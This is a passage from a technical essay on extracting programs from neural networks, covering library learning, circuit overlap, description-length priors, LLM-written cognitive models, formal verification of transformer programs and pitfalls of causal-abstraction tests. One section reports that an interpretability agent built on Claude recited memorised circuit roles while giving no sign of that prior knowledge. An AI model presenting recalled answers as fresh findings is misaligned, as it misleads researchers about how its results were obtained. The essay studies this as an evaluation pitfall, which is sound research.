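But the word "decompiling" in the title is a metaphor. The guide outputs probabilities for library functions directly, so nobody had to work out how it computes them. A transformer that sorts numbers has no such output, so extracting its mechanism would require a guide that takes a network as input and proposes programs for it, like the one in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*. The programs it proposes would depend on the random programs used to train it, which brings back the problem of the proposer's biases.

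### Telling whether two networks share an algorithm

Library learning assumes that different networks have steps in common. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first describing the algorithm.

The method makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. The variant should be closer about half the time if the two networks use the same algorithm, and nearly always if they use different ones. This gives a "congruity" score from 0 (clearly different) to 1 (indistinguishable).

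To calibrate the score, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms by hand for deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, built them into transformers and generated 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The four algorithms based on sorting averaged 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the two based on counting. Results on pretrained models agreed with earlier findings. For sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia family. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

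A score like this could show when two dissimilar programs come from networks with the same algorithm, which would mean the difference comes from the extraction. It could also identify held-out networks that are a weak test because they repeat a training network's algorithm.

However, middling scores are hard to interpret. The score between GPT-2's next-word prediction and its part-of-speech identification was 0.48, higher than the average between different sorting-based solutions to a single problem. The method also requires knowing which components are safe to alter, so someone has to find a circuit first. And it compares whole algorithms rather than the fragments that make up a library. Two networks could share a "previous token" step but use it for quite different purposes.

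### Parts that recur everywhere

Compression favors whatever recurs, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives a reason to be wary of that. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five language models. For each example, they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLPs that mattered most, then defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples.

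These circuits were very consistent. With one of the two methods for scoring components, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's components. Removing this circuit also usually hurt performance more than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs. By the usual standards, these circuits would be good explanations.

But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage. Removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more. Circuits built from individual MLP neurons were specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but the task's circuit covered a median of just 3.9% of each example's neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which was an attention sink.

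Earlier studies had taken shared components as a sign that two tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani argue that the components may instead be needed for every task. A library learned from such circuits could fill up with general components that would help little in explaining any particular task. Unlike Claude's boilerplate, these components are actually in the network, so a control with shuffled data wouldn't remove them.

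The finding doesn't rule out a useful library, because it concerns the network's parts and not the operations they perform. One MLP can do different things for different tasks, and different heads can perform the same operation. General machinery may also be worth naming, since a function that appears in every program still makes each of them shorter. To find out whether a learned function is general or specific to certain tasks, a researcher could disable it wherever it occurs in a network that performs several tasks. If it is specific to some of them, disabling it should damage those much more than the rest.

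## Do learned or open-ended vocabularies remove the researchers' assumptions?

Researchers who use a learned library or a language model don't have to write a list of operations by hand, but their results still depend on other choices they make. Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) expect the same in psychology, where language models have begun to write programs that model human thinking. In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, they argue that automation shifts researchers' effort from listing possible explanations to choosing representations, constraints and decisive tests.

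### Where the assumptions enter

| Choice | Approach | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Starting primitives | Learned library | Which programs the first search finds, and so what there is to compress |
| Set of tasks or networks | Learned library | Which patterns recur often enough to become functions |
| Cost function | Learned library | Which recurring patterns get a name |
| Code and papers in the training data | Language model | Which programs the model is likely to write |
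| Wording of the prompt | Language model | Which kinds of pattern the model looks for |
| Helper functions | Language model | Which operations are easy to write |
| Form of the data | Both | Which parts of the network a program can describe |
| Score and pass mark | Both | Which candidates survive |

MIPS avoids the language-model rows, because it extracts programs without any human code, but people still chose its ten operations.

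Some of these choices rule out explanations completely. In the attention study by Hayes and colleagues, each program receives only a sentence as input, so no program can refer to the network's internal variables, whichever model writes it. Jagadish and colleagues write, in discussing languages for describing experiments, that "no search procedure can discover what the representation forbids." Python itself rules out very little, so the main concern with it is that the prompt and the training data make some programs much more likely than others.

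Good tests limit the harm a biased proposer can do. If Claude suggests a grammatical rule only because its training data contained a lot of linguistics, and the rule fails causal replacement, the researcher discards it. But no test can recover an explanation that nobody proposed. Codex could write out the vowels for LILO because people already had that concept. Existing human concepts suit tasks that people designed, but a trained network may rely on a category that nobody has named.

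### A prompt that suggests grammar

The prompt in the attention study shows how specific these assumptions can be. Hayes and colleagues suggested positional and grammatical patterns, and also supplied functions that match GPT-2's tokens to the words in spaCy's grammatical analysis. With these functions, a program that finds the head of a phrase takes only a few lines.

The prompt's suggestions don't include matching repeated tokens, which is what an induction head does. Claude could still propose it, since one line of Python can compare two tokens, but the prompt makes grammatical explanations more likely. The choice of text matters too. Children's stories contain little computer code, so a head that matches brackets in code would have had little chance to show that behavior.

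The finding that grammatical programs are more common in GPT-2's middle layers is better supported than the total number of grammatical programs. The prompt's hints could also have inflated that total, as could the later sorting into categories, which the program-writing model based on the programs' written descriptions. Neither easily explains the difference between layers, because the instructions were the same for every layer and the attention data determined which program fitted each head.

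### Changing languages costs at most a constant

A theorem from the 1960s seems to suggest that the choice of language hardly matters. For a universal language $U$, one that can express every computable function, let $K_U(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string $x$. The *invariance theorem* states that for two suitable universal languages $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that

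$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every string } x.$$

The proof uses an interpreter for $V$ written in $U$. Attaching it to any $V$ program gives a $U$ program that does the same thing and is longer by a fixed amount. The same argument works in the other direction. If each interpreter takes 1,000 bits and the shortest program for $x$ takes a million, switching languages changes the shortest program's length by at most 0.1%.

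Extracted programs are much shorter than a million bits. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov, one of the theorem's discoverers, thought that program lengths in reasonable languages should agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. With ten equally probable operations, each one takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits to specify, so the eight-operation sorting program takes about 27 bits. A difference of hundreds of bits would be many times larger than the program.

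Even one extra primitive can reverse a ranking. Suppose two programs explain the same network, and program A uses six operations while B uses nine. Now suppose a second library has one extra function, which replaces five of B's operations with a single call:

| | Length of A | Length of B | Which the prior favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten operations | 19.9 bits | 29.9 bits | A, by 1,000 to 1 |
| Eleven operations | 20.8 bits | 17.3 bits | B, by 11 to 1 |

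Both libraries can express both programs, and the network is the same in each case. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which studies the complexity of short sequences, calls the dependence of complexity on the choice of machine "a fundamental problem" and notes that for any sequence, some machine makes its complexity minimal. Similarly, adding `sort` to a language minimizes the complexity of describing a network that sorts.

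Even the theorem's weak guarantee may not apply to library learning. A language that required every symbol twice would still be universal, but its programs would be twice as long, so the added length would not be constant. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) therefore applies the theorem to languages that are "additively optimal", meaning they can imitate any other language with programs that are longer by at most a fixed number of bits. The usual way of assigning code lengths to library functions doesn't ensure this. Doubling a library of equally probable functions makes every call one bit longer, so the added length grows with the number of calls in the program.

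More data can overcome the choice of language only if the competing programs make different predictions. If a network departs from its program on 5% of inputs, as assumed earlier, each input where one program predicts the network's output and the other doesn't provides about 7.4 bits of evidence for the first program. About 27 such inputs would cancel a 200-bit advantage that the language gave the other program. But two programs that both sort correctly give the same output for every input, so the choice between them depends on the prior unless the researcher also tests their internal steps against the network's.

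### Programs that surprised the experts

The best evidence that open-ended proposals can go beyond existing theories comes from psychology. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly rewrite Python programs to predict choices in a task where people or animals learn from rewards. Researchers had been building models of this task by hand for years, and the new programs predicted behaviour better than the best of those models for all three species studied.

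The prompt influenced these results. *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025), a related study of rats, found that prompts describing the data and suggesting a standard framework, reinforcement learning, led to better programs than uninformative prompts. An ordinary neural network still predicted the rats' choices significantly better than any of the programs, so the search had not found a program that captured everything predictable about those choices.

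A follow-up by Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, closed most of that gap. It used a stronger search on five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and fruit flies. The best-fitting programs beat the hand-made models on all five datasets and predicted about as well as neural networks overall.

Some of the programs also contradicted standard theory. In one experiment, people repeatedly chose among four options that paid between 1 and 100 points. A standard model keeps an estimated value for each option and, after each choice, moves the chosen option's value part of the way towards the reward. The discovered programs instead replaced the chosen option's value with the latest reward and moved the other values towards an average of recent rewards. If people learn this way, a high reward on the last turn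 should make them repeat the choice, but high rewards before that should make them switch, because those rewards raised the values of the alternatives. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the data.

The programs still used familiar terms such as "learning rate" and "q-values", and one prompt asked the model to add an idea commonly used in the literature. The programs were new mostly in how they combined and changed familiar parts. Kasenberg and colleagues at first mistook the rule for the chosen option for the standard one. They noticed the difference only after automatic tests showed that they could simplify the code without losing accuracy. Familiar terms can therefore make a new mechanism hard to notice, even for researchers who are looking for one.

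Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, applied the same kind of search to language models playing rock-paper-scissors against simple bots. They wanted to avoid relying on theories of human play, which might miss what is different about a language model. The best simple programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same basic parts, a learned value for each move and a model for predicting the opponent, but Gemini's opponent model was more elaborate.

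That may accurately describe how Gemini plays. But another Gemini model wrote the programs, and Wang and colleagues note that such a model can draw on existing theories of human strategy. We can't tell from this result whether Gemini plays like a more sophisticated person or whether the program writer just tends to describe players that way.

All these programs describe behaviour, and Kasenberg and colleagues caution that they may not match the brain's mechanisms. The programs' success shows that a language model can propose something experts had missed. Applying the method to a network's internals would require an equally open-ended vocabulary and interventions on the network.

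### When the answer is in the training data

When a language model explains a well-known network, its training data may already include the published explanation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of six circuits that people had already explained. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component, including experiments, and its explanations looked competitive with the experts'.

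Without letting Claude run any experiments, they then asked it about one of these, GPT-2's circuit for completing the sentences about John and Mary with the right name. Claude listed individual attention heads by layer and number, along with their published roles. For a different circuit, which Claude didn't say it recognised, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one.

The memorisation was easy to miss. Claude's analysis of the first circuit contained no mention of prior knowledge of the task. Most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, and they did not match the published roles exactly. GPT-5, which graded the explanations, also showed signs of having memorised this circuit.

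To find out whether the agent used its experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with shuffled versions:

$$(1-\alpha) \cdot \text{real result} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled result}.$$

The agent's accuracy changed little at low values of $\alpha$ but fell substantially above 0.7. An agent that only recited the paper would do equally well at every value, so memory alone can't explain these results.

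An agent might still rely on a subtler form of recall, using the data to choose from a list of roles it already knows, such as "copies the correct name" or "attends to the previous token". Shuffling would break that kind of matching too, so it can't rule this out. Such an agent could do well on published circuits and fail on a component whose role isn't on its list. HYVE withholds its five role labels while the agent forms a hypothesis, but it can't remove what the underlying model learned in training. Khan and colleagues also left two versions of the name-completion circuit out of their benchmark because an agent might remember them.

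Comparing an agent's explanations with published ones also penalises the agent for disagreeing with experts who are wrong. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. A proposer free of human assumptions would sometimes produce explanations like "not a previous-token head" and be scored lower for them.

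### Fit against readability

A vocabulary far from human concepts might describe a network more accurately but be harder to understand. Kasenberg and colleagues measured a version of this trade-off using Halstead effort, which estimates how hard a program is to understand from the number and variety of its symbols. Their best-fitting programs required 12.7 times the effort of the hand-made models. They then asked a language model to simplify the programs while keeping a set share of the improvement over the hand-made models:

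| Share of the improvement to keep | Effort compared with the best-fitting program | How readable the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| No simplification | 100% | Very long and repetitive |
| At least 90% | 30% | Often not fully understandable |
| At least 75% | 14% | Understandable with moderate effort |
| At least 50% | 9.8% | Readily understandable |

On average, the simplest programs needed only 59% of the effort of the hand-made models, and 54 of the 58 discovered programs still predicted behaviour significantly better than those models. So a better fit doesn't always require a less readable program, but keeping the program readable becomes difficult when researchers want the last part of the improvement.

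Halstead effort doesn't measure whether the ideas in a program are familiar. An unnamed matrix from a transformer counts as one symbol, just as `prev` does, but a person might need days to interpret the matrix. A search that minimises symbol counts could produce short programs that nobody understands. A search that favours readable names could describe the network's steps using existing concepts that don't fit them. Researchers have to decide how much accuracy to give up for readability, and they should report what a program loses when they simplify it.

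### How to test for independence

Researchers could measure the influence of these assumptions by changing one choice at a time, repeating the extraction, and checking which functions still appear. They should compare what the functions compute, because the code will differ. For example, MIPS and the Discrete Transformer expressed the same test on two bits in Boolean and arithmetic form.

Cost constants are the easiest to vary. In Stitch's three-program example, the cost constant for an argument variable determined which function entered the library. Researchers could easily run the extraction with several values and report the range over which each function stays in the library.

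Changing the proposer is less informative if both proposers are language models. Claude and GPT learned from many of the same textbooks and research papers, so they may agree because of that shared training. At least one proposer should be a search that has learned nothing from human text, such as plain enumeration, even if it can only handle short programs.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, show how such a comparison can work. They studied wrong answers to puzzles in which people infer a rule for transforming coloured grids. A language model edited a correct program for each puzzle until it produced a person's wrong answer. The researchers also tried every possible one-line edit, over 16 million of them. With 15 attempts per answer, the language model found 89% of the matching programs that this exhaustive search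 found. It also explained about twice as many wrong answers as the search did, because it could change several lines at once. For mechanism extraction, the missing 11% would be especially interesting, because any feature those programs shared would reveal a kind of program that the language model tends to miss.

LeGris and colleagues also measured a bias in their method. Their editing procedure could only shorten programs or leave their length unchanged, so shorter programs for people's mistakes might not mean that people oversimplify. The researchers therefore ran the procedure on correct answers too. Programs for mistakes were 19.1% shorter than the hand-written correct ones, and programs for correct answers were 5.2% shorter. The procedure alone can't explain the 13.9-percentage-point difference.

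Prompt changes need more careful interpretation. A researcher could remove the grammatical hints and spaCy from the attention study, or replace them with hints about repeated tokens. If the grammatical programs then disappeared, the original hints might have created a false pattern, or they might have helped Claude find a real one. The second explanation is plausible because informative prompts led to better programs in the rat study. To tell the two apart, the researcher could test the programs from both prompts on the same held-out sentences and with the same causal replacements. If the programs written with grammatical hints did better, the hints had helped the search.

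Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need a human explanation to compare against. If an agent is right that two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the network's predictions. By this measure, the experts' groups of heads were more consistent than random groups on all five circuits tested, and the agent's groups usually fell between the two. The test checks only which heads belong together, so an agent could group them correctly and still describe their job wrongly.

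The strongest test would use networks with planted algorithms that no one would guess. Khan and colleagues' benchmark already uses networks with known algorithms, but most of the tasks are familiar ones such as counting and sorting. A better test would combine a familiar task with an unusual method. For example, a network could add two digits $a$ and $b$ and keep only the last digit of the sum, but do so by computing

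$$(a - b) + 2b \pmod{10}.$$

The network's outputs match those of ordinary addition for all 100 inputs, so a proposer that relied on outputs or expectations would almost certainly propose that it adds $a$ and $b$ directly. An intervention could show otherwise. On (4, 8), the network outputs 2. Suppose a researcher overwrites the component that holds $a - b$ with its value from (5, 1), which is 4. The network then adds 4 to 16 and outputs 0. If the component had held $a$, the output would have been 3.

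The training method behind the benchmark's networks could probably plant such an algorithm, because it ties chosen components to chosen steps of a program. Researchers could then train ordinary networks on the same task and see whether the proposer explains them differently from the planted ones. They should generate many of the planted programs at random, since even algorithms designed to be unfamiliar will reflect what their designers can imagine.

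## What does an open-ended vocabulary cost in verifiability?

A researcher who has extracted a program might want to prove something about the program itself, as Michaud and colleagues did when they proved that an extracted program adds every pair of ten-bit numbers correctly. The researcher might also want to prove that the network computes its answers by the program's steps. An open-ended vocabulary mainly affects the first kind of proof, which it can make impossible in the worst case. The second kind is difficult whatever language the program is written in.

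### Why no tool can check every Python program

Suppose someone had a tool that could tell, for any Python program, whether it sorts every list correctly. They could then take any other program `p` and write:

```
def q(items):
    p()
    return sorted(items)
```

Suppose a tool could decide whether any given Python program sorts every list correctly. For any program `p`, we could then write a program `q` that runs `p` and then sorts its input list. `q` sorts every list if `p` eventually stops, and never returns anything if `p` runs forever. The tool's answer for `q` would therefore show whether `p` stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. Rice's theorem extends the result to any question about what a program computes, except questions that have the same answer for all programs. No tool can decide, for every pair of Python programs, whether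 they always give the same output either.

This is a worst-case result, and people routinely prove properties of particular Python programs. Most programs that a language model writes for an attention head probably contain nothing more complex than a loop over the words of a sentence. If a program halts on every input and there are finitely many inputs, a computer can test them all.

A more practical problem is that Python programs can call almost anything. The attention programs of Hayes and colleagues can call spaCy, so a proof about one of them might also have to cover the neural network inside spaCy's parser.

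### Proofs for strings of any length

C-RASP, the counting language that Huang and colleagues compared with D-RASP, has no open-ended loops or outside packages. A program is a fixed list of rules that a computer evaluates at each position of a string. The main operation, `#`, counts the positions so far at which some condition holds. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, give a program for recognising properly nested brackets, which looks like this with more readable names:

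```
opened    = #(symbol is "[")
closed    = #(symbol is "]")
violation = opened < closed
accept    = (#violation == 0) and (opened == closed)
```

For the string `[]][`, both counts end at 2, but the third symbol is a closing bracket with no matching opening bracket before it. The program records a violation there and rejects the string.

A C-RASP program stops on every input, so checking it on all strings up to a given length will always finish eventually. Checking it on strings of every length is much harder. Jiang and colleagues point out that even for C-RASP, no procedure can always decide whether a program recognises a trivial language, such as one that contains no strings. Restricting programs to C-RASP still helps, because it keeps them simple enough that existing tools can often handle them.

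Their method translates C-RASP into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems in which a variable can refer to its own previous value. `#violation` becomes a running total, equal to the previous total, plus 1 if the current position has a violation. A tool called Kind2 then tries to prove a property by induction, by showing that it holds at the first position and carries over from each position to the next. Kind2 also searches for a string that breaks the property. It can check whether a program accepts every string, whether it accepts only strings that a second program accepts, and whether two programs accept exactly the same strings.

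Jiang and colleagues combined this with a search that learns C-RASP programs from examples. The search randomly changes one rule at a time and favours changes that reduce errors or program size. Whenever Kind2 finds a string on which the new program and a reference program disagree, the search adds that string to the examples and continues. With a limit of 300 seconds per language, the search found programs that Kind2 proved equivalent to the reference for 15 of 18 languages. Checking took 10 to 91 seconds for each. With labelled examples and only a partial specification, the search succeeded for 11 of the 18.

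These programs are small; the ones printed in the paper have between 2 and 20 rules. They also don't come from trained networks, so the proofs don't show how any transformer works. A restricted form of D-RASP is equivalent to C-RASP, so someone could in principle translate some extracted programs and check them with Kind2. But most extracted programs still contain unnamed matrices of real numbers, which would probably make this much harder.

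A proof of equivalence also shows that a program is correct only if the reference program is correct. The paper's appendix defines the majority language as the strings with at least as many a's as b's. The program printed below that definition accepts a string if it has at least as many b's as a's, so it rejects `aab`. Kind2 could prove another program equivalent to this one without revealing the mistake, because it doesn't use the English definition.

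### What a learned library inherits

Because learned functions are only abbreviations, a checker can expand them until only the starting primitives remain. A program that uses functions learned from C-RASP primitives is therefore still a C-RASP program, and the same tools can check it. A program built from the 1959 Lisp primitives with `Y` might never stop, and expanding its learned functions doesn't change that. A library of Python functions written by a language model is no easier to check than other Python.

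Expansion can make programs very long. Suppose the first learned function calls a primitive twice, and each of nine later functions calls the previous one twice. One call to the last function then expands into 1,024 primitive calls.

A library can also make proofs shorter. Someone could prove once that `filter` returns only elements of the original list, and then use that as a lemma wherever a program calls `filter`. This works best if the learned functions' behavior is easy to state, which compression doesn't guarantee.

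### Networks that convert directly into programs

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) puts the restrictions into the network itself. The Discrete Transformer builds on its architecture, which gives each variable its own part of the residual stream. An ordinary attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A table of 0s and 1s determines which key matches each query, and the head copies the value from the nearest matching position. A second kind of head counts matches instead. Each MLP is a lookup table.

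As in the Discrete Transformer, training gradually narrows blends of options to single choices. A simple procedure then converts the finished network into a Python program that uses only a very small part of the language and always stops. How easy a program is to check depends on which operations it can use, whatever language it is written in.

The finished network contains only these discrete choices and a final step that adds up scores, so the program and the network are the same computation in two notations. This settles the second proof by construction but often lowers accuracy. With short inputs, Friedman and colleagues found programs that were more than 99% accurate on five of seven tasks. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, and by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

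The narrowing can also change what the network does. *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) describes an addition network that answered 90.50% of problems correctly partway through training, while it was still blending options. The program extracted at that point answered 14.16% correctly. The program is therefore an exact description of the network only after the blending has ended.

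### Perfect scores and wrong programs

Lee and colleagues trained 2,160 of these networks on nine tasks. They found that the usual practice of scoring individual tokens can make a program look much better than it is. Their best initial program for listing the values in a sequence from most to least frequent got 82.89% of tokens right but only 16.45% of complete answers.

Even a program with a perfect score on complete answers could fail on other inputs. One program, which replaced each value in a list with the number of times it occurs, got every sampled test right. But given seven copies of 4, it output 6 at every position. Its code counted to seven correctly, but no training example had required the answer 7, so 7 wasn't among the labels it could output. A sorting program with a perfect score turned six 3s into a 1 followed by five 3s.

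Lee and colleagues found such errors by encoding the program as logical constraints and using the solver Z3 to search for an input that makes its answer wrong. They accepted a counterexample only if the extracted Python program also gave the wrong answer. For some tasks they also ran the network on every permitted input. A second counting network of the same size failed on 42 of 335,922 inputs, and each of those 42 contained some value six or seven times. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts, all five retrained networks answered all 335,922 inputs correctly.

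These are the best programs they obtained after changing the training for several tasks:

| Task | Tokens correct | Complete answers correct | Result of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each value | 100% | 100% | No errors on lists of up to seven values |
| Count the values that are equally frequent | 100% | 100% | No errors on lists of up to seven values |
| Sort | 100% | 100% | No errors on lists of up to six values |
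| Reverse | 99.96% | 99.79% | Turns 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3 |
| Add | 94.09% | 76.30% | Gives 31 for 19 + 22 |
| Rank by frequency | 86.18% | 57.60% | Errors even on lists of two values |

The proofs cover only short inputs because checking time rises quickly with input length. For the program in the second row, Z3 took about 100 minutes to check lists of six values and hadn't finished lists of seven after eight hours. Running the program on all 279,936 lists of seven values was more practical. But each extra value multiplies the number of lists by six, so there are about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ lists of twenty values. Kind2's proofs cover strings of any length, but for far simpler programs.

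A correct program can still be hard to understand. The frequency-ranking programs each have more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, and Lee and colleagues could explain individual errors but did not recover the ranking algorithm. One of the retrained counting programs is right on every input in its range, but "it counts the copies" would be a poor description of how it works. For seven copies of 4, it counts to seven and then adds up the seven counts to get 49. The count of seven alone would favour the answer 6, and the 49 shifts the final score towards 7.

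### How many tests does a large search need?

A language model can easily write thousands of candidate programs, which raises the chance that a wrong one passes random tests by luck. A program that disagrees with the network on 1% of inputs passes 100 random tests with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$. If a model writes 1,000 such programs, about 366 pass.

For $m$ candidates that are each wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the chance that at least one passes $n$ tests is at most $m(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Keeping this below 5% requires

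$$n \ge \frac{\ln(20m)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

| Candidates | Tests needed if each is wrong on 1% of inputs | If each is wrong on 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 298 | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 985 | about 99,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,673 | about 168,000 |

The number of tests needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate programs. For a 1% error rate, going from one candidate to a thousand adds fewer than 700 tests. A researcher can avoid these extra tests by choosing the best candidate on one sample and testing it alone on about 298 fresh inputs, as long as they don't keep choosing new candidates until one passes. The inputs must be fresh because the formula assumes that the tests didn't influence the candidates, which is false if the language model revises its program after seeing which tests it failed.

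Rare errors increase the number of random tests needed much more than extra candidates do. The counting network that failed on 42 of 335,922 inputs is wrong about once in 8,000, so it would take about 24,000 tests, drawn uniformly from the whole range, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one error. Exhaustive checking catches every error, however many candidates there are. Lee and colleagues picked their one fully correct sorting network from about 30 retraining runs, but this selection doesn't weaken the result because they tested all 19,530 inputs.

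I think two other risks are larger, and more random tests don't help with either. The network may later receive inputs unlike those in the sample, or the program may give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Intervention experiments detect the second problem only if they test the actual claim, and HYVE's experiments often didn't.

### Using an explanation to prove something about the network

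Running a network on every input proves how accurate it is, but the proof is as long as the list of inputs and doesn't explain how the network works. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to shorten the proof by using an understanding of the network. They studied one-layer, attention-only transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers.

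For example, there are 16.8 million lists of four numbers between 0 and 63. Suppose the explanation is that the attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. A checking program can compute from the weights how strongly attention favours the larger number in each of the 4,096 possible pairs, then bound how much the smaller numbers could interfere in the worst case. Together, these calculations guarantee a minimum accuracy over all the lists, even though the checker never runs the network on most of them.

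*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a general method in which a checker takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a worst-case bound on the network's performance. If the explanation is wrong, a sound checker still returns a true bound, but probably a useless one, such as "at least 3% accurate". A tight bound from a short proof is therefore evidence that the explanation captures how the network works. Gross and colleagues found preliminary support for this, since proofs that used more understanding needed less computation. The tightness of the bound could also serve as a grade for the explanation.

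The bound is on task accuracy. For mechanism extraction, one could instead try to bound how often the extracted program's output matches the network's, including when the network is wrong. That would guarantee a level of match accuracy instead of only estimating it.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, the small leftovers that an explanation doesn't account for. A worst-case proof has to assume that they all shift the result in the same harmful direction. If a hundred leftovers can each shift a score by 0.1, the proof must allow for a total shift of 10, although the typical shift would be about 1 if their signs were random. In a deep network, these allowances would build up until the bound was too loose to be useful. Gross and colleagues suggest proving guarantees about typical cases instead. Their networks had no layer normalisation, and they could only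 slightly shorten the part of the proof about what the attention head copies.

### When the translation does the work

Proofs like these are infeasible for large networks, so researchers usually support claims about internal steps with interchange interventions. These interventions require a translation between the network's activations and the program's values. If the translation can be any function, the test provides no evidence for the claim.

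*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The two most important of the theorem's five assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different hidden states and that, for every possible output, some hidden state produces it. The others are that the inputs are countable, that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps, and that the network solves the task.

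This can happen in the network that adds $x$, $y$ and $z$. Suppose that at some layer it stores the three numbers in scrambled form and hasn't added any of them yet. An unrestricted translation can unscramble them, add $x$ and $y$, and output the sum as the program's intermediate value. After a swap, it can compute the program's answer and produce a hidden state that makes the network give that answer. The network then passes every swap test even though the translation did the addition.

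This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible translations, themselves neural networks, for a task like the one about John and Mary. These translations reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task, and also worked on small trained models that had never learned it. Linear translations gave more sensible results, with scores that rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training.

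Sutter and colleagues themselves point out that the theorem shows only that a suitable translation exists, and that finding it could amount to extreme overfitting. When the training and test sentences used different names, the learned translation did badly on the test sentences. This suggests that testing a translation on held-out data is a useful check, but the test data must differ enough from the training data, since the translations did work on new sentences with familiar names.

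*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a more philosophical reply. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore define "implements" relative to a class of allowed translations, which has to suit the purpose of the explanation. In one network that compares pairs of objects, rotating the activations was enough to reveal the expected algorithm. They knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model encodes an algorithm's variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks sometimes do.

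I find this convincing as a definition, but it leaves the researcher to choose the class, and even linear translations can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, and nothing reads its output. A linear translation can combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swaps along the combined direction then make it look as though the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

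They found a realistic case in Llama-3.1-8B. Many people would guess that a model adding two-digit numbers has a variable for carrying the one. They couldn't find such a variable using rotations, but they did using a slightly more flexible linear translation, and swapping it changed the tens digit as expected. Yet removing the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model apparently doesn't need the variable to add, although it might have compensated for the loss.

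*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each of the program's variables is represented.

An open-ended vocabulary is riskier if the language model also writes the translation, because the translation's code can then compute things that the network doesn't. Researchers should fix the class of translations before the search begins and count the translation's size as part of the explanation's description length. They should also run the same search on an untrained network as a control.

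Some methods avoid the problem by not learning a translation between program and network. D-RASP derives its matrices algebraically from the network's weights, so the remaining doubt comes from simplification and pruning, whose effect is measured by match accuracy. Causal replacement of attention heads puts the program's table directly into the head.

### Four vocabularies compared

| | Test against the network's outputs | Replace a network component | Prove a property of the program | Prove that it describes the network |
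|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written DSL | Yes, by running it | Yes, if its steps correspond to components | Often automatic for small programs or short inputs | Exact for finished Transformer Programs, and for D-RASP before pruning if the layer normalisation assumption holds |
| Learned library | Yes, by running it | Yes, but approximate functions need retesting | As for the starting language, after expanding the functions | As for the starting language, if each rewrite is exact |
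| Free Python | Yes, by running it | Yes, as with attention heads | No method works for every program, but some allow individual proofs or exhaustive checks | No general method; comparing all outputs on a finite domain leaves the internal steps open |
| Natural language | Only through a person's or model's predictions | Not until someone turns it into code | Not until someone states it formally | Not directly, but it can guide a compact proof |
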